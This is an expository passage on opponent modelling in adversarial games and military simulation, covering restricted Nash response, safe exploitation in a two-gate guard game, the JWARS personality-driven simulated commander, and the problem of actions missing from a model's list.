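The attacker can fake the habit without giving up any gains. While the guard is still gathering evidence and covering A three-quarters of the time, an attack on either gate gains 0.75 on average. The attacker can therefore go to A nearly every day until the guard stops covering B, then gain 1 a day at B until the guard notices the change. An attacker gives up more to fake a habit that involves real mistakes.

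Restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson and colleagues developed for poker in 2007, allows for the possibility that the model is wrong. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the predicted habit with probability w and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's own policy. It chooses the policy that does best against this mixture. In the gate game, always covering A gives an expected loss of 0.1w + (1 − w), which is less than 0.75 if w is above 0.28. If w is lower, the guard does better with the 3/4 policy. Poker has many more decisions, so varying w produces a range of compromises between exploiting a habit and guarding against a trick.

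The method leaves the agent to choose w, and a skilled deceiver will try to make a high w seem justified. Safe exploitation, which Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm analysed for repeated games, is stricter and lets the agent risk only what its opponent has already given away through mistakes. The agent's expected result over the whole contest therefore never falls below the value of the game.

In the two-gate game, neither attack is a mistake against the 3/4 policy, so the attacker gives nothing away and the guard may not risk anything. With the third gate from the earlier example, the best policy concedes 1.2 at A or C but only 1 at B, so every attack on B gives the guard 0.2. After five such attacks, the guard has gained 1 and can use a policy that might lose up to 2.2 the next day. The guard can then cover B with a probability of up to about 73 per cent for that day. If the attacker goes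 to B again, the average loss falls from 1 to 0.27. If the attacker was only pretending to favour B, the trick gains no more than the attacker already gave up by attacking there.

This protection works only if the agent knows the value of the game, as the guard does here. A poker program can estimate that value, but a commander in a campaign usually cannot. The commander also has no long series of identical rounds in which to win back a loss.

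### A commander with a personality

Military simulations have modelled opponents with rules rather than learned predictions. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes a simulated commander for the Joint Warfare System (JWARS), a US simulation for analysing campaigns. The commander combines fuzzy rules with a search like that of a chess program.

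The search starts from the commander's picture of the battlefield. It tries every feasible combination of manoeuvres by the two sides, runs a simplified simulation of the resulting battles, and repeats this up to a time limit. Fuzzy rules then score the final situations on losses, supplies and distance from the objective. With three options for each side, there are 9 combinations after one step and 729 after three, so the developers worried that the search would slow JWARS down.

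Personality affects how the commander compares the outcomes. The program takes scores from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which rates people on four scales, one of which runs from "thinking" to "feeling". One rule gives a commander at the "feeling" end a benevolent attitude towards others. Another makes a benevolent commander less satisfied with outcomes that involve friendly deaths, and a third makes them concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome.

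Suppose an attack might score +10 or −8, while defending might score +3 or +1. A commander who seeks the greatest gain attacks, and one who wants to avoid the worst outcome defends. Under Vakas and colleagues' rules, one personality type typically attacked at once with a stronger force, while the opposite type spent longer preparing. An enemy who knew that a commander feared the worst outcome could exploit this by threatening a disastrous but unlikely one.

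The full design met more of the requirements for an opponent model than most scripts do. Each commander was to have an estimate of the enemy's doctrine, of what the enemy could see, and of what the enemy believed about the commander. This would have allowed for deception. But the working prototype had only three manoeuvres (attack, defend and withdraw), and both sides used the same rules and treated their perceptions as the truth.

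Vakas and colleagues did not compare the simulated commanders with real ones, and many psychologists doubt that the Myers-Briggs types predict behaviour well. The design lets users replace Myers-Briggs with another theory of personality. The developers expected that gathering widely credible data would take several years.

By 1998, the National Research Council had collected complaints about simulated forces. Its panel called for forces that were less predictable, more intelligent and more adaptable, with realistic differences between individuals. It also wanted better models of large units and organisations. JWARS addressed individual differences through personality and intelligence through search. Its developers noted that fuzzy rules could learn from experience, but they had not yet tried this.

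A model of a person also needs human limits. In its 1997 report, the National Research Council warned that a simulated soldier with unlimited attention would have superhuman abilities. Real people forget things under pressure and fall back on their training. For example, a soldier who has practised firing directly at the enemy may do so when indirect fire would work better. An opponent model that left out such habits would predict a more flexible enemy than the agent faced.

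In AFCEA's *Representing Humans Proves Problematic*, Harold Hawkins of the US Office of Naval Research estimated that one detailed model cost several million dollars. Developers rarely reused each other's work, partly because the original programmers had documented it badly and moved on. Two other specialists told AFCEA that most models described an average over many people. Such a model may suit an exercise against a typical enemy, but it helps little against a commander like Van Riper, whose choices in Millennium Challenge were highly atypical.

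### Actions missing from both the model and the data

The first requirement, a list of the actions the person might consider, is the hardest to meet outside board games. Maia can assign a probability to every legal chess move because the rules define them all. Quantal response also divides probability among listed options, so if the list leaves out gate C, the formula assigns zero probability to an attack there, however accurate the estimate of η.

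More data prepares a system for an action only if somebody has already tried that action. The Marines used a cardboard box to fool a person detector, and another day of data on them walking would not have prepared it for the box. Similarly, OpenAI could train its Dota 2 agent to handle an early magic wand only after Pajkatt had won with one.

The National Research Council found that the military models of 1997 chose actions from a list by looking up preferences that experts had supplied for each situation, so they could not evaluate a new action without going back to an expert. A software commander that searches ahead, as in JWARS, can evaluate a new plan by simulating it, provided that the simulator represents whatever makes the plan work. For example, a simulator in which all orders travel by radio cannot predict the effect of sending them by motorcycle.

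An agent can still detect that its model is failing if a person repeatedly does things to which the model gives a very low probability. It can then stop relying on the model's predictions and return to a more cautious policy, or alert a human operator. The agent could also set aside some probability, say 5 per cent, for actions that nobody has listed. This might justify keeping a few guards in reserve, but it would not indicate where to send them.
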